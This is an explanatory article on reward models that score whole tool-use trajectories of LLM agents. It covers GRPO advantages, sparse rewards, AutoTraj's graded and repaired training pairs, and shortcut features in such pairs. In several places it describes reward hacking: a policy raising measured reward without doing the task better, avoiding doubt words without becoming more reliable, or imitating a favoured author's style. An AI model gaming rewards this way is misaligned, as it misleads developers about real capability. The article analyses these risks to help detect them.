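# Reward models that score whole tool-use trajectories: training on ranked good and bad examples and use in reinforcement learning

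## Tool-using agents, trajectories and group-based reinforcement learning

A trajectory reward model gives one score to the complete record of an AI agent's attempt at a task. The agent is a large language model that can call outside tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, while working toward an answer. Developers train the reward model on pairs of better and worse attempts at the same question. They then use its score as part of the reward when they train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent makes many attempts and each update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. More commonly, developers reward the agent only for a correct final answer. Critics say this provides too little information per attempt, and that some of the information is wrong. Both criticisms depend on how the training algorithm uses rewards to update the agent.

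The example throughout is a training method called AutoTraj. *Guided by Trajectories* (Gong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, using a search engine and a code interpreter as tools. AutoTraj repairs poor attempts with a second language model, trains a reward model on the poor and repaired versions, and adds the reward model's score to the usual rewards during reinforcement learning.

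### Trajectories

Gong and colleagues write a trajectory as a sequence of $K$ steps:

$$\tau = (r_k, t_k, e_k)_{k=1}^{K}$$

Here $r_k$ is the reasoning text at step $k$, $t_k$ is the tool call, and $e_k$ is the tool's result. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives the query and all earlier steps and writes $r_k$ and $t_k$. Software outside the model executes the call and appends $e_k$ to the text. The loop repeats until the policy gives a final answer or the text reaches its maximum length. Gong and colleagues use a separate symbol for the final answer, but for simplicity, "trajectory" here includes the answer.

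Take an invented query: how many years after the Eiffel Tower did the Empire State Building open?

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need both opening years. | Search: opening years of the Eiffel Tower and the Empire State Building | 1889 and 1931 |
| 2 | I subtract the earlier year from the later one. | Code: 1931 − 1889 | 42 |
| End | The final answer is 42. | none | none |

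*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains models to use a search engine. The policy wraps each search query in a pair of tags. When the closing tag appears, the software pauses generation, runs the search, inserts the retrieved passages between another pair of tags and lets the policy continue. If the policy produces neither a valid search nor an answer, the software inserts a fixed message that the action was incorrect. A trajectory therefore mixes the policy's own text with text the software inserted, which matters for training.

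### Imitation first, then reward

AutoTraj, like many such systems, trains in two stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the policy to imitate example trajectories by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example, given the tokens before it. The second stage, reinforcement learning, trains the policy on its own attempts, called rollouts.

Training on examples comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows now and then. Gong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when merely prompted to use tools, often ignored the instructions and made no tool calls. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, Verma (2026) describes a run on a task far too hard for the model, where the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. A stronger starting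 model can do without the first stage. DeepSeek skipped it for R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone raised the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained its successor on thousands of example solutions before reinforcement learning.

Two simple rewards are the most common in the second stage. A format reward checks whether the output has the required structure, such as reasoning and answer inside the right tags. An answer-only reward, also called an outcome reward, depends only on the final answer or end state. *DeepSeek-R1* adds the two with equal weight. Jin and colleagues drop the format reward because their model already followed the structure well. Their reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference string and 0 otherwise.

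AutoTraj's format reward is 1 or −1. Its answer reward is the token-level F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the predicted answer's tokens that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's tokens that occur in the prediction). If the reference is "42 years" and the policy answers "42", precision is 1, recall is ½, and F1 is about 0.67. The answer reward can therefore take values between 0 and 1 even without a trajectory score.

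DeepSeek and the Search-R1 team chose not to use learned reward models for this kind of task. DeepSeek wanted to avoid reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to raise the measured reward without doing the task better, and the extra resources needed to retrain the reward model. A trajectory reward model brings back the risk of reward hacking, so it is worth using only if it provides something that the simple rewards lack.

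### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the weight update in this family of algorithms as a product of two factors. One is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make an action more likely. The other is the advantage, a score for the action based on how much better the attempt was than some average. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the advantage.

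An older method, PPO, estimates that average with a second trained model, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, and AutoTraj uses it. For each query the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

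The group's average reward is the baseline, so no second model has to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* notes that comparing outputs within a group suits learned reward models, because developers usually train them on comparisons between outputs for the same question. AutoTraj, for example, trains its reward model with a pairwise ranking loss.

When the reward is a single number for the whole rollout, every token that the policy wrote in that rollout receives the same advantage $A_i$. For each token the algorithm computes $\rho$, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy generated it, and maximises

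$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

The clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability much in one update. A separate penalty, the KL term, grows as the policy diverges from a fixed reference copy of itself.

Tool results stay in the text, and the policy conditions on them, but the training code masks their tokens, leaving them out of the loss. Without the mask, a good rollout would train the policy to predict the web passages it retrieved. Jin and colleagues also mask retrieved tokens in the KL term, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) does the same. AutoTraj masks the results of both its tools.

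*ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains search agents against a simulated search engine, measured the effect of the mask on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The average score over seven question-answering datasets was 36.07 with the mask and 34.53 without it. This gain in accuracy is modest, and two of the datasets showed no difference, but the reward during training also fell substantially without the mask.

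### Groups with no variance

Suppose that four rollouts answer the query about the two buildings, and that the first two are right. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training makes every token that the policy wrote in the first two rollouts more likely and every such token in the other two less likely. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$, gets ±0.87, which changes nothing of substance.)

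With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the rare success this large weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, which gives +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that this removes a bias towards questions on which nearly all rollouts agree, but may be worse when it matters to learn from a single success.

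If all four rollouts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0, and every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, which would give 0/0, so implementations such as that of Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, add a small constant to the denominator, which makes all four advantages 0. The same happens with rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, so the policy learns as little from four correct answers as from four wrong ones. This is precisely what "sparse reward" means under GRPO. The KL term may still change the weights a little, but *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) explains that the update then favors no rollout over another. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a study of multi-turn tool calling, adds that the advantages are also nearly 0 when the rewards differ but their spread is tiny compared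 with the constant in the denominator.

If the rollouts are independent and the reward is 0 or 1, a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's chance of answering the query correctly and $G$ is the number of rollouts. With four rollouts, this probability is 12.5% at $p = 0.5$ and about 66% at $p = 0.9$. Larger groups are unanimous less often. With the 16 rollouts per question that DeepSeek used for R1, the probability is about 19% at $p = 0.9$, though it is still about 85% at $p = 0.99$. Training pushes $p$ towards 1, so useful groups tend to become rarer as the policy improves.

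Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on single-turn tool calls and a 4-billion-parameter model on multi-turn ones. In both runs, only around 20% of the prompts gave a useful signal, even though the team had already removed prompts from the single-turn set that were too easy or too hard. Over most of training, if every rollout solved a prompt in one pass through the data, there was a better than 80% chance (90% in the multi-turn run) that every rollout would solve it in the next. Their rollouts are single responses to a given conversation history, not whole trajectories, so the 20% figure is only a rough guide for agents like AutoTraj.

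A training run can still be working when a high share of its groups are empty. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because 70% of the steps showed zero reward. In those steps, every attempt in the group was wrong, but the model was learning steadily from the other groups. Empty groups do waste computation, and the model makes no progress on the hardest queries.

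This complaint applies only partly to AutoTraj, which scores answers with F1. Two partly correct text answers can earn different F1 scores, so rewards within a group tie less often on such questions than they would under exact matching. When the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, F1 behaves like a 0-or-1 reward and ties become common again. A trajectory score could break these ties if the rule for combining rewards lets it affect the total.

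### Lucky answers and late slips

The second complaint applies even when a group contains both correct and incorrect final answers. Suppose one rollout finds the wrong years, 1887 and 1929, but gets full reward because their difference is 42, the correct answer. Another finds the right years, 1889 and 1931, and calculates 42, but writes 24 as its final answer. It gets no reward, and training makes its good search and correct calculation less likely along with the final mistake. Gong and colleagues give this as a main reason for scoring the trajectory as well as the answer.

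Correct answers are often lucky or badly supported. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 trajectories from research agents built on three leading models of 2025 and had experts check where each went wrong. Of the trajectories that reached the right answer, 36.9% contained at least one error. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected did not count as errors by themselves. Smaller models appear to do worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) estimates that 50% to 69% of correct answers from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had flawed reasoning. The highest figure was for Qwen-2.5-7B, which is from the model family that AutoTraj starts from. These estimates depend on an automatic score with a cut-off of 0.8, and a different cut-off would change them.

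*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) found that many steps in failed trajectories closely resembled steps in successful ones, yet received the same negative advantage as the steps around them.

None of these studies measures how much harm the misplaced rewards do in training, but there is reason to expect less than the percentages suggest. Subtracting two wrong years, for example, seldom gives the right difference. Over thousands of queries a bad method fails more often than it succeeds, so the average update should still discourage it. Answer-only rewards cannot correct a bad method that works reliably on the training questions, such as answering from memory without searching when the questions concern famous buildings.

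### Two meanings of "dense"

Gong and colleagues say that their trajectory reward model supplies "denser and more stable supervision signals" than answer-level rewards. Experiments can test whether the signals are more stable, but whether they are denser depends on the definition, because the literature uses "dense" in two senses.

A reward can be called dense, as opposed to sparse, because it is graded, taking many values on a continuous scale rather than two, or because it is per-step, arriving at every reasoning step or tool call rather than only at the end. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses the word in both senses on the same page, once for a single edit distance between the whole output and the target, and once for the scores a process reward model gives to intermediate steps. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*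 (2026) reserves "reward density" for finer-grained feedback within the response, and criticizes the single score at the end for not identifying the steps that contributed to the result.

A trajectory reward model gives each rollout a single graded score rather than a score for each step. Suppose that all four rollouts in a group are correct and the model scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With only the answer reward of 1, the group has no variance. Adding the trajectory scores produces advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so a lucky answer with a poor trajectory can now fall below the group's average.

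Each of these advantages still applies to a whole rollout. If the best rollout contains a pointless search, training reinforces that search with the same +1.34 as everything else the policy wrote in it. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the score differences, so scores of 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 would produce practically the same four advantages. When the answers all agree, the reward model's ranking therefore has its full effect on the update, whether the gaps between its scores reflect real differences in quality or noise.

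*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of the same algorithm that uses per-step rewards. A process reward model scores each step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Two tokens in one rollout can then receive different advantages, which is impossible with a single trajectory score, however finely graded.

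## Building pairs of good and bad trajectories for the same query

Each training example for a trajectory reward model consists of one query, two trajectories that attempt it, and a label for the better one. If the two trajectories answered different queries, the model could learn to score how easy the query is instead of how good the attempt is. Trajectories for easy queries tend to be shorter and more often correct, so the model might give a high score to any trajectory for an easy query. Those scores would be useless under GRPO, which compares each trajectory only with others for the same query.

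Developers also have to decide which trajectory in each pair is better. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so they use a formula, a panel of language models, or a comparison with a reference solution, or they deliberately damage a good trajectory to create the worse one. The reward model then learns any mistakes in the resulting labels along with the correct judgments.

### How AutoTraj grades trajectories

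Gong and colleagues took 10,000 questions and answers from the training data of an earlier system, Tool-Star, and discarded the accompanying example trajectories. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not call tools reliably, so to generate new trajectories they trained their own copy of AutoTIR, a model that learns through reinforcement learning whether to search, run code or use no tool. They generated only two trajectories per question because their computing budget was limited, and each trajectory had at most three tool calls.

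Of the 20,000 trajectories, 11,587 ended in a wrong answer and went straight into the low-quality set. The other 8,413 received a quality score:

$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{conf}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{len}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{rep}}$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1.

- Confidence, $S_{\text{conf}}$, is 0 if the trajectory contains a word that suggests doubt, such as "maybe", "unsure", "guess", "seems", "perhaps", "probably" or "recheck". Otherwise it is 1.
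- Length, $S_{\text{len}} = \exp\!\big(-(\ell - \ell_q)^2 / 2\sigma^2\big)$, compares the trajectory's length $\ell$ with $\ell_q$, the length of the shortest correct trajectory for the same question. The constant $\sigma$ controls how fast the score falls. A trajectory that exceeds the shortest one by exactly $\sigma$ scores $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.607.
- Repetition, $S_{\text{rep}}$, is 1 minus the rate at which short word sequences recur in the text, so a higher value means less repetition.

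The team looked at small batches of scores and chose two thresholds for turning scores into labels. If any of a question's correct trajectories scores above 0.86, the best one is labeled high quality and the rest low. But if all of them score above 0.9, all are labeled high quality, so that a trivial difference between two good trajectories doesn't turn one into a bad example. This procedure labeled 5,938 of the correct trajectories high quality and 2,475 low.

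Take a correct trajectory with none of the listed words, a length score of 0.607 and a repetition score of 0.95. Its total is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.607 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.867$$

which just passes 0.86. If the word "recheck" occurs anywhere in it, the confidence score drops to 0 and the total to 0.467.

This trajectory passes 0.86 but may still not get the high rating. Its length score is below 1, which means the other attempt at the question was also correct, and shorter. If the shorter attempt has the same repetition score and no listed word, it scores 0.985 and gets the high rating, while the longer one counts as low quality because it is under 0.9. The longer one gets the high rating only if the shorter one contains a listed word or is extremely repetitive, with a repetition score below about 0.56.

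The confidence score has far more influence than its weight of 0.4 suggests. Length and repetition add up to at most 0.6, so a single listed word forces a low rating however good the rest of the trajectory is. When only one of the two attempts is correct, it is automatically the shortest correct one, so its length score is 1. If it contains no listed word, it then passes with any repetition score above 0.53. For such questions, the rating therefore depends mostly on whether the answer is right and whether the text avoids the listed words.

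Gong and colleagues chose these measures because low-quality trajectories in their preliminary experiments often showed hesitation, poor length or repetition. That is plausible as a statistical tendency, since an agent that writes "maybe" at every step is probably struggling. But the rule applies to each trajectory separately, and some doubt is justified. Suppose an agent searches for the year the Eiffel Tower opened and gets 1887, the year construction began. If it writes "I should recheck this", searches again and finds 1889, it has done what a careful researcher would do, but the formula rates it low. The trained agent may then learn to avoid the words without becoming more reliable. As written, the rule also covers tool results, so a retrieved encyclopedia passage containing "probably" could lower the trajectory's rating.

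### Repair by a larger model

Many projects simply discard low-quality trajectories. AutoTraj passes them to a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and asks for a better version.

For a trajectory with a wrong answer, the larger model must first identify where the reasoning failed, why it failed (a misunderstanding, logical flaw, calculation mistake or misuse of a tool), and how the mistake led to the answer. For a correct but low-quality trajectory, it looks for redundant reasoning, unclear logic and vague words. In both cases, the model leaves this analysis out of its output and writes a new trajectory from scratch. The prompts allow at most three tool calls, ask for concise reasoning, and forbid words such as "perhaps", "might" and "likely". When the original answer was wrong, the prompt does not include the right one. AutoTraj then checks the new answer and grades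 the new trajectory with the same formula. A repair succeeds only if it passes the high-quality threshold.

| Original trajectory | Number | Successful repairs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, low quality | 2,475 | 1,491 | 60% |
| Wrong answer | 11,587 | 5,687 | 49% |
| Total | 14,062 | 7,178 | 51% |

The 7,178 successfully repaired trajectories join the 5,938 original high-quality ones in the supervised fine-tuning data, making 13,116 examples. Each repaired trajectory also forms a pair with the one it replaces, and these pairs are the reward model's whole training set. The 6,884 trajectories that the larger model failed to repair go unused, since Gong and colleagues made only one attempt at each.

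The paper shows one repair of each kind. In the first, the original agent wrote faulty code, got a wrong intermediate result, noticed the problem, rewrote the code and reached the right answer. The repaired version has correct code from the start. In the second, the original agent started with a search that was too broad, got irrelevant results and reached a wrong answer. The repaired version uses a series of precise, connected searches.

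The coding pair sensibly ranks writing correct code at once above fixing it later. But an agent also needs to learn that once its code has failed, correcting the mistake is better than carrying on with a bad result. To learn this from pairs, a reward model needs examples in which the better trajectory makes a mistake and recovers. AutoTraj probably has few of these, because its repair prompts specify short, confident reasoning and its grading rejects any trajectory that contains "recheck".

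The repairs widen the range of questions. Gong and colleagues sorted the questions behind the high-quality trajectories by length, which they treat as a rough sign of difficulty, and found that adding the repaired trajectories raised the share of questions over 60 tokens by 3.2%. This is weak evidence about difficulty, since a short question can be very hard, but one would expect the repairs to add harder questions because the original model's successes come from questions it could already handle.

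### Most pairs contain a wrong answer

In 5,687 of the 7,178 pairs (79%), the better trajectory has a right final answer and the worse one has a wrong answer. In the other 1,491, both trajectories are correct. In reinforcement learning, however, AutoTraj uses the trajectory score only for rollouts whose answer has an F1 score above 0. Most of the pairs therefore train the reward model to tell right trajectories from wrong ones, even though its main use is ranking trajectories that are at least partly right.

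High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can rank one correct trajectory above another. A model that always spotted the wrong answer but could only guess between two correct trajectories would still order about 90% of AutoTraj's pairs correctly (all of the 79% with one wrong answer, and half of the remaining 21%). But its scores would be noise within a group of four correct rollouts, where a trajectory score should help.

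The mismatch could also be actively harmful. The reward model is given the query and the trajectory but no reference answer, so it has to predict from the text whether the answer is wrong. Irrelevant search results and repeated attempts would be natural clues because they often precede failure, but they can be misleading among correct rollouts. If an agent gets poor results at first and persists until it finds the answer, a reward model trained mainly on failures may score it much like an agent that failed.

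The wrong-answer pairs are still useful, because a wrong text answer can easily score an F1 above 0. One of Gong and colleagues' example questions asks whether the Battle of Peleliu or the Battle of Belleau Wood occurred earlier. The correct answer is Belleau Wood. A rollout that answers "Battle of Peleliu" shares two words with the reference "Battle of Belleau Wood", which gives precision 2/3, recall 1/2 and F1 of 0.57. This wrong answer passes the gate, so a reward model that can recognise a failed trajectory would be useful there. The wrong-answer pairs should be least useful for mathematics problems with a single number as the answer, where F1 gives no partial credit and only the pairs of two correct trajectories match the later task.

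Nobody has measured how much this hurts AutoTraj. One could train a second reward model on equal numbers of each kind of pair and compare the two models on held-out pairs of correct trajectories. More pairs of the useful kind would be easy to find, because AutoTIR's two attempts at a question already form one whenever both are correct and the formula rates one high and the other low. Gong and colleagues leave these pairs out.

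### Natural attempts, planted errors and small edits

Pairs that are both difficult and fair take a lot of work to build, as *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 trajectory pairs for testing reward models, though developers can also train on pairs built this way. The set covers four kinds of situation: planning a complex task, recovering from tool errors, recognising that no available tool is suitable, and refusing unsafe requests.

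The tasks and tools come from Toucan, a public collection of tool-use trajectories. For each task, the team ran several language models with different prompts and sampling settings, which produced good attempts and genuine mistakes in the same environment. These natural rollouts make up 70% of the trajectories. They contain mistakes that agents make on their own, but developers cannot choose which mistakes appear, and rare ones may hardly appear at all.

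In another 8%, a program inserted errors using fixed rules. A rule may drop a budget limit, swap the order of two tasks, change a sum, replace a name with a similar one, or repeat a failed tool call unchanged. For the query about the two buildings, a rule might replace the Empire State Building with the Chrysler Building, which opened a year earlier, changing the answer to 41.

A language model produces the last 22% by making small edits to one of the highest-scoring trajectories. It changes only the text that the agent wrote and leaves every tool call and tool result as it was. Each edit introduces one fault, such as reliance on a condition that the user has since changed. In the example, the code would still return 42, but the agent would report 24. The two versions are almost identical, including in authorship and length, so a reward model has to detect the fault itself to rank them correctly.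 In AutoTraj's repairs, by contrast, the larger model rewrites everything, so the pair may differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

Small edits leave the tool calls unchanged, so they cannot produce examples of bad or unnecessary searches. A reward model trained only on these edits might learn to check the agent's prose against the tool results and ignore whether the calls were sensible.

Language models give each trajectory three scores from 1 to 5, using separate criteria for each kind of situation, and the median becomes the final score. In planning tasks, for example, a trajectory gets 1 if the agent attributes a fact to a tool that never returned it, and 4 if it is correct but makes one or two redundant calls. If the judgments differ by two points or more, disagree about a critical fault, or leave candidates tied, the team has the case reviewed again and discards it if it remains unclear.

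Wang and colleagues then pair a strong trajectory with a weaker one. Pairs whose scores differ by two points or more are labeled easy, and those that differ by one point are labeled near misses. A final judge compares the two trajectories directly, and the pair is kept only if this judge ranks them in the same order as the scores. The filters make the labels more reliable but remove the pairs that are closest in quality. The remaining comparisons are therefore probably clearer than many in reinforcement learning, where a reward model may have to score two nearly equal rollouts. Even so, the best evaluator tested averaged only about 70% on these pairs.

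The models that generated the trajectories are different from those that judged them, which reduces the risk that a judge favors its own writing. However, GPT-5 made some of the small edits, and GPT-5.1, one of the judges, may well favor the output of such a closely related model.

Two people also independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

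| Kind of situation | Pairs checked | Cohen's kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unsafe requests | 51 | 0.86 | 93% |
| No suitable tool | 80 | 0.81 | 91% |
| Recovering from tool errors | 80 | 0.75 | 88% |
| Complex planning | 80 | 0.71 | 86% |

The last column assumes that each side of a pair is the better one about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Agreement between the two people is high, and lowest for planning, where quality is most a matter of judgment. This shows that the question has a fairly clear answer for most pairs, but it is only indirect evidence that the language models gave the same answer. For a training set, it would be more useful to know how often the people agreed with the automatic labels.

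Wang and colleagues also tried to control for length. In six of their seven groups of pairs, the average lengths of the better and worse trajectories differ by about 5% or less. The exception is refusals, where the better trajectories average 1,219 tokens and the worse ones 2,233. These figures include the tool descriptions, which are identical on both sides. Without them, the worse trajectories are about 2.7 times as long, probably because refusing takes a sentence while helping with a harmful request takes many steps. A reward model could therefore do well on these 51 pairs by scoring the shorter trajectory higher, even if it had learned nothing about safety.

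### Negatives written to order

The easiest way to get bad trajectories is to invent them. In *ARMAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that help an agent choose between candidate trajectories, using an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write both the good and the bad trajectory in each training pair.

The procedure builds the good trajectory first. The language model proposes a task, and an agent attempts it. The agent often fails, so the language model rewrites the task description to fit what the agent actually did. If the agent was supposed to move a jug to the kitchen but only found it, the new task might be to find the jug. The trajectory is now a success by definition, so the procedure can produce correct examples without an answer key. However, it doesn't measure how well the agent worked, so a clumsy trajectory becomes a good example as easily as an elegant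 one.

To make the bad trajectory, the language model changes some of the actions so that the trajectory no longer meets all the requirements of the task. This produced 2,436 pairs for a simulated online shop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld (a text-based simulation of simple science experiments), and 37,885 for a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

The published examples vary greatly in difficulty. In the shop example, a customer wants a 6-watt speaker for less than $50, and the agent in the bad trajectory buys a 20-watt one and claims that it matches. This pair is useful because a reward model has to compare the request with the product page to detect the error. In the ScienceWorld example, the task is to move a jug to a green box, but the agent in the bad trajectory tries to connect a painting to the kitchen and then itself to a bathtub. The simulation rejects the second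 action as unknown. A real agent is unlikely to fail in quite this way, and a reward model can reject the trajectory without using the task description. The number puzzle has a similar flaw, because the bad solution produces 4 instead of 24.

The reward models still improved the agent's scores. In ScienceWorld, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored 29.9 on familiar kinds of task with its single most probable attempt, and 35.7 when the reward model chose among up to ten attempts. With a reward model trained on pairs written by a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the agent scored 34.7, so the model that writes the pairs need not be large. The number of pairs mattered more. With one twenty-fifth of the data, about 160 pairs, the score fell to 29.3, no better than the single attempt.

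Despite this success, invented negatives may not work as well for reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of ten attempts by a weak agent often requires only rejecting obvious failures, and Chen and colleagues saw the largest average gains with their weakest agents. A trajectory reward that ranks several correct rollouts must make much finer distinctions.

A program can also create bad examples by damaging a correct plan. Hao and Li (2026), in *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining*, trained a reward model for agents that operate ordinary software. Their plans are lists of named skills, such as "search and navigate", "edit a document" and "send a message", without any record of the agent carrying them out. Each of the 1,275 training conversations came with one annotated plan as the good example. A program made three bad versions of each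 plan by swapping, replacing, deleting, inserting or duplicating skills, which gave about 3,825 pairs.

The program also estimates how bad each version is. It calculates a plan's similarity to the annotated plan as a weighted sum: 0.45 for how much of the beginning matches, 0.30 for the longest sequence of skills in the same order in both plans, 0.20 for shared skills in any order, and 0.05 for similar length. The drop in similarity becomes the margin by which the good plan's reward should exceed the bad one's.

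These weights can penalize a harmless change more than one that makes the plan fail. Suppose that the annotated plan has four different skills, and that each part of the sum is a fraction of the plan's length. Swapping the two middle skills lowers the similarity from 1 to about 0.59, while leaving out the last skill lowers it only to 0.75. If the last skill is to send the finished report, the plan without it fails entirely. Swapping the middle skills may be harmless, because many tasks have more than one workable order, but the similarity measure counts any departure from the single annotated plan as a mistake.

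In reinforcement learning with this reward, the policy's accuracy at predicting the right skills rose only from 18.5% to 20.5% on its training data and fell from 55.8% to 44.2% on a separate web-browsing benchmark. Always predicting the most common skill would have scored 34.9% on the training data. Hao and Li warn against blaming the reward model alone, since other parts of the system were also weak. They describe its score as measuring similarity to the annotated plans, which is different from estimating success.

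### Labels from reference tool calls

When the correct tool call is known, a program can grade an attempt without a judge. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *One Model to Critique Them All* to build 30,000 pairs for a family of reward models called ToolRM. For programming tasks, unit tests can grade the attempts.

The conversations came from seven public datasets, and each was cut at the points where the assistant replies. Each piece contains the conversation so far and the reply that followed, which serves as the reference once its tool calls have passed a validity check. Five language models then wrote their own replies to the same conversation.

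A reply scores 0 if it has the wrong number of tool calls or any duplicate calls. Otherwise, the program matches each reference call with the most similar call to the same tool and divides the number of identical arguments by the number of distinct argument names in the two calls. It averages these results over the reference calls to get the reply's score. Suppose the reference call is a search for a flight from Paris to Rome on May 3. A reply that has the right cities but searches for May 5 gets two of three arguments right and scores 0.67. A reply that gets all three right but adds an argument for economy class scores 0.75, so it becomes the better reply in a pair.

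The team dropped conversations in which every reply was perfect, because they offer no contrast, and those in which no reply was perfect, because the reference may be faulty. From the rest they chose pairs with both large and small differences in score, balanced the seven sources, and preferred complex calls. Li and colleagues had first tried training a model to predict the scores directly, but it learned to reproduce the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they turned to pairs. Chen and colleagues also found that training on pairs worked better. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 35.7 with a reward model trained on pairs and 27.5 with one trained to classify trajectories one at a time.

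These labels are objective and easy to compute, but they would work poorly for AutoTraj. A flight search has a few arguments with definite values, while a web search or a piece of code is free text. The queries "Eiffel Tower opening year" and "when did the Eiffel Tower open" are equally good, but the formula would score the second 0 if the first were the reference. Conversely, when neither the reference nor the reply contains a tool call, the reply scores 1 regardless of its content.

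ToolRM's pairs also compare single replies after a fixed history, so they cannot show whether a series of reasonable calls leads to the answer, or whether correcting an early mistake was worth the time. Judging either requires complete trajectories, and a single reference is unlikely to cover all the good ways to reach the answer.

### Shortcuts in the pairs

A reward model learns whatever separates the better trajectories from the worse ones in its training data. Quality is often hard to detect, and if a simpler feature separates the pairs equally well, the model can fit the data using that feature without learning to detect quality. Every method of building pairs leaves some such features in the data.

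| Pairs | Number | Source of the worse side | A possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTraj (Gong and colleagues) | 7,178 | AutoTIR's low-quality attempts | The better side always comes from the larger model |
| Plan-RewardBench (Wang and colleagues) | 1,171 | Natural attempts, planted errors, small edits | The worse side is much longer in refusal pairs |
| ARMAP (Chen and colleagues) | 44,385 in the three main environments | Actions changed by a language model | Some worse sides contain impossible actions |
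| Skill plans (Hao and Li) | About 3,825 | Damage by a program | Some worse plans contain duplicated skills |
| ToolRM (Li and colleagues) | 30,000 | Lower-scoring replies from five models | A stronger model may write the better side more often |

Authorship is the most serious case, because in every AutoTraj pair the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the better trajectory and AutoTIR wrote the worse one. It is uncertain how easily a reward model could tell their writing apart. Both models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which should make their writing similar, but AutoTIR was trained separately with reinforcement learning, and the larger model was told to be concise and to avoid a list of words. Those instructions alone would leave a recognisable style. The grading adds a second clue, since no successful repair contains a listed word, so any trajectory in a pair that does contain one is the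 worse of the two.

This shortcut probably remains harmful in reinforcement learning, even though the policy writes all the rollouts. Before that stage, the policy learned to imitate 13,116 trajectories, of which the larger model wrote 55% and AutoTIR 45%, so its rollouts are likely to sometimes resemble one author and sometimes the other. A reward model that had learned to recognise authors would give higher scores to rollouts in the larger model's style, and training would move the policy toward that style. The measured reward would then rise whether or not the agent searched or calculated any better.

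Length and style are harder to judge, because they are sometimes part of quality. A trajectory with three pointless searches is longer than one without them, and also worse. Removing every difference in length from the training pairs would remove some useful information about efficiency. But if the differences stay, the reward model may prefer short trajectories even when the extra steps were necessary, as with the second search that corrected the year of the Eiffel Tower.

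A simple test shows how far shortcuts could carry a reward model:

1. Divide the pairs into a training set and a test set, with no question in both.
2. Describe each trajectory only by superficial features. These could be its length, the number of tool calls, the punctuation and formatting, the number of words that express doubt, and the frequency of common words such as "so" and "then", which can reveal the author.
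3. Train a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, to pick the better trajectory in each pair from the differences between these features.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, where guessing would give 50%.

The classifier gets no information about the query, the facts or the logic. If it picks the right trajectory 55% of the time, superficial features reveal little about which trajectory is better. If it reaches 92% and the full reward model reaches 94%, nearly all of the reward model's accuracy above chance could come from those features. Repeating the test with one feature at a time shows which features are responsible. Gong and colleagues do not report such a test, although it is more important for AutoTraj's pairs than for most.

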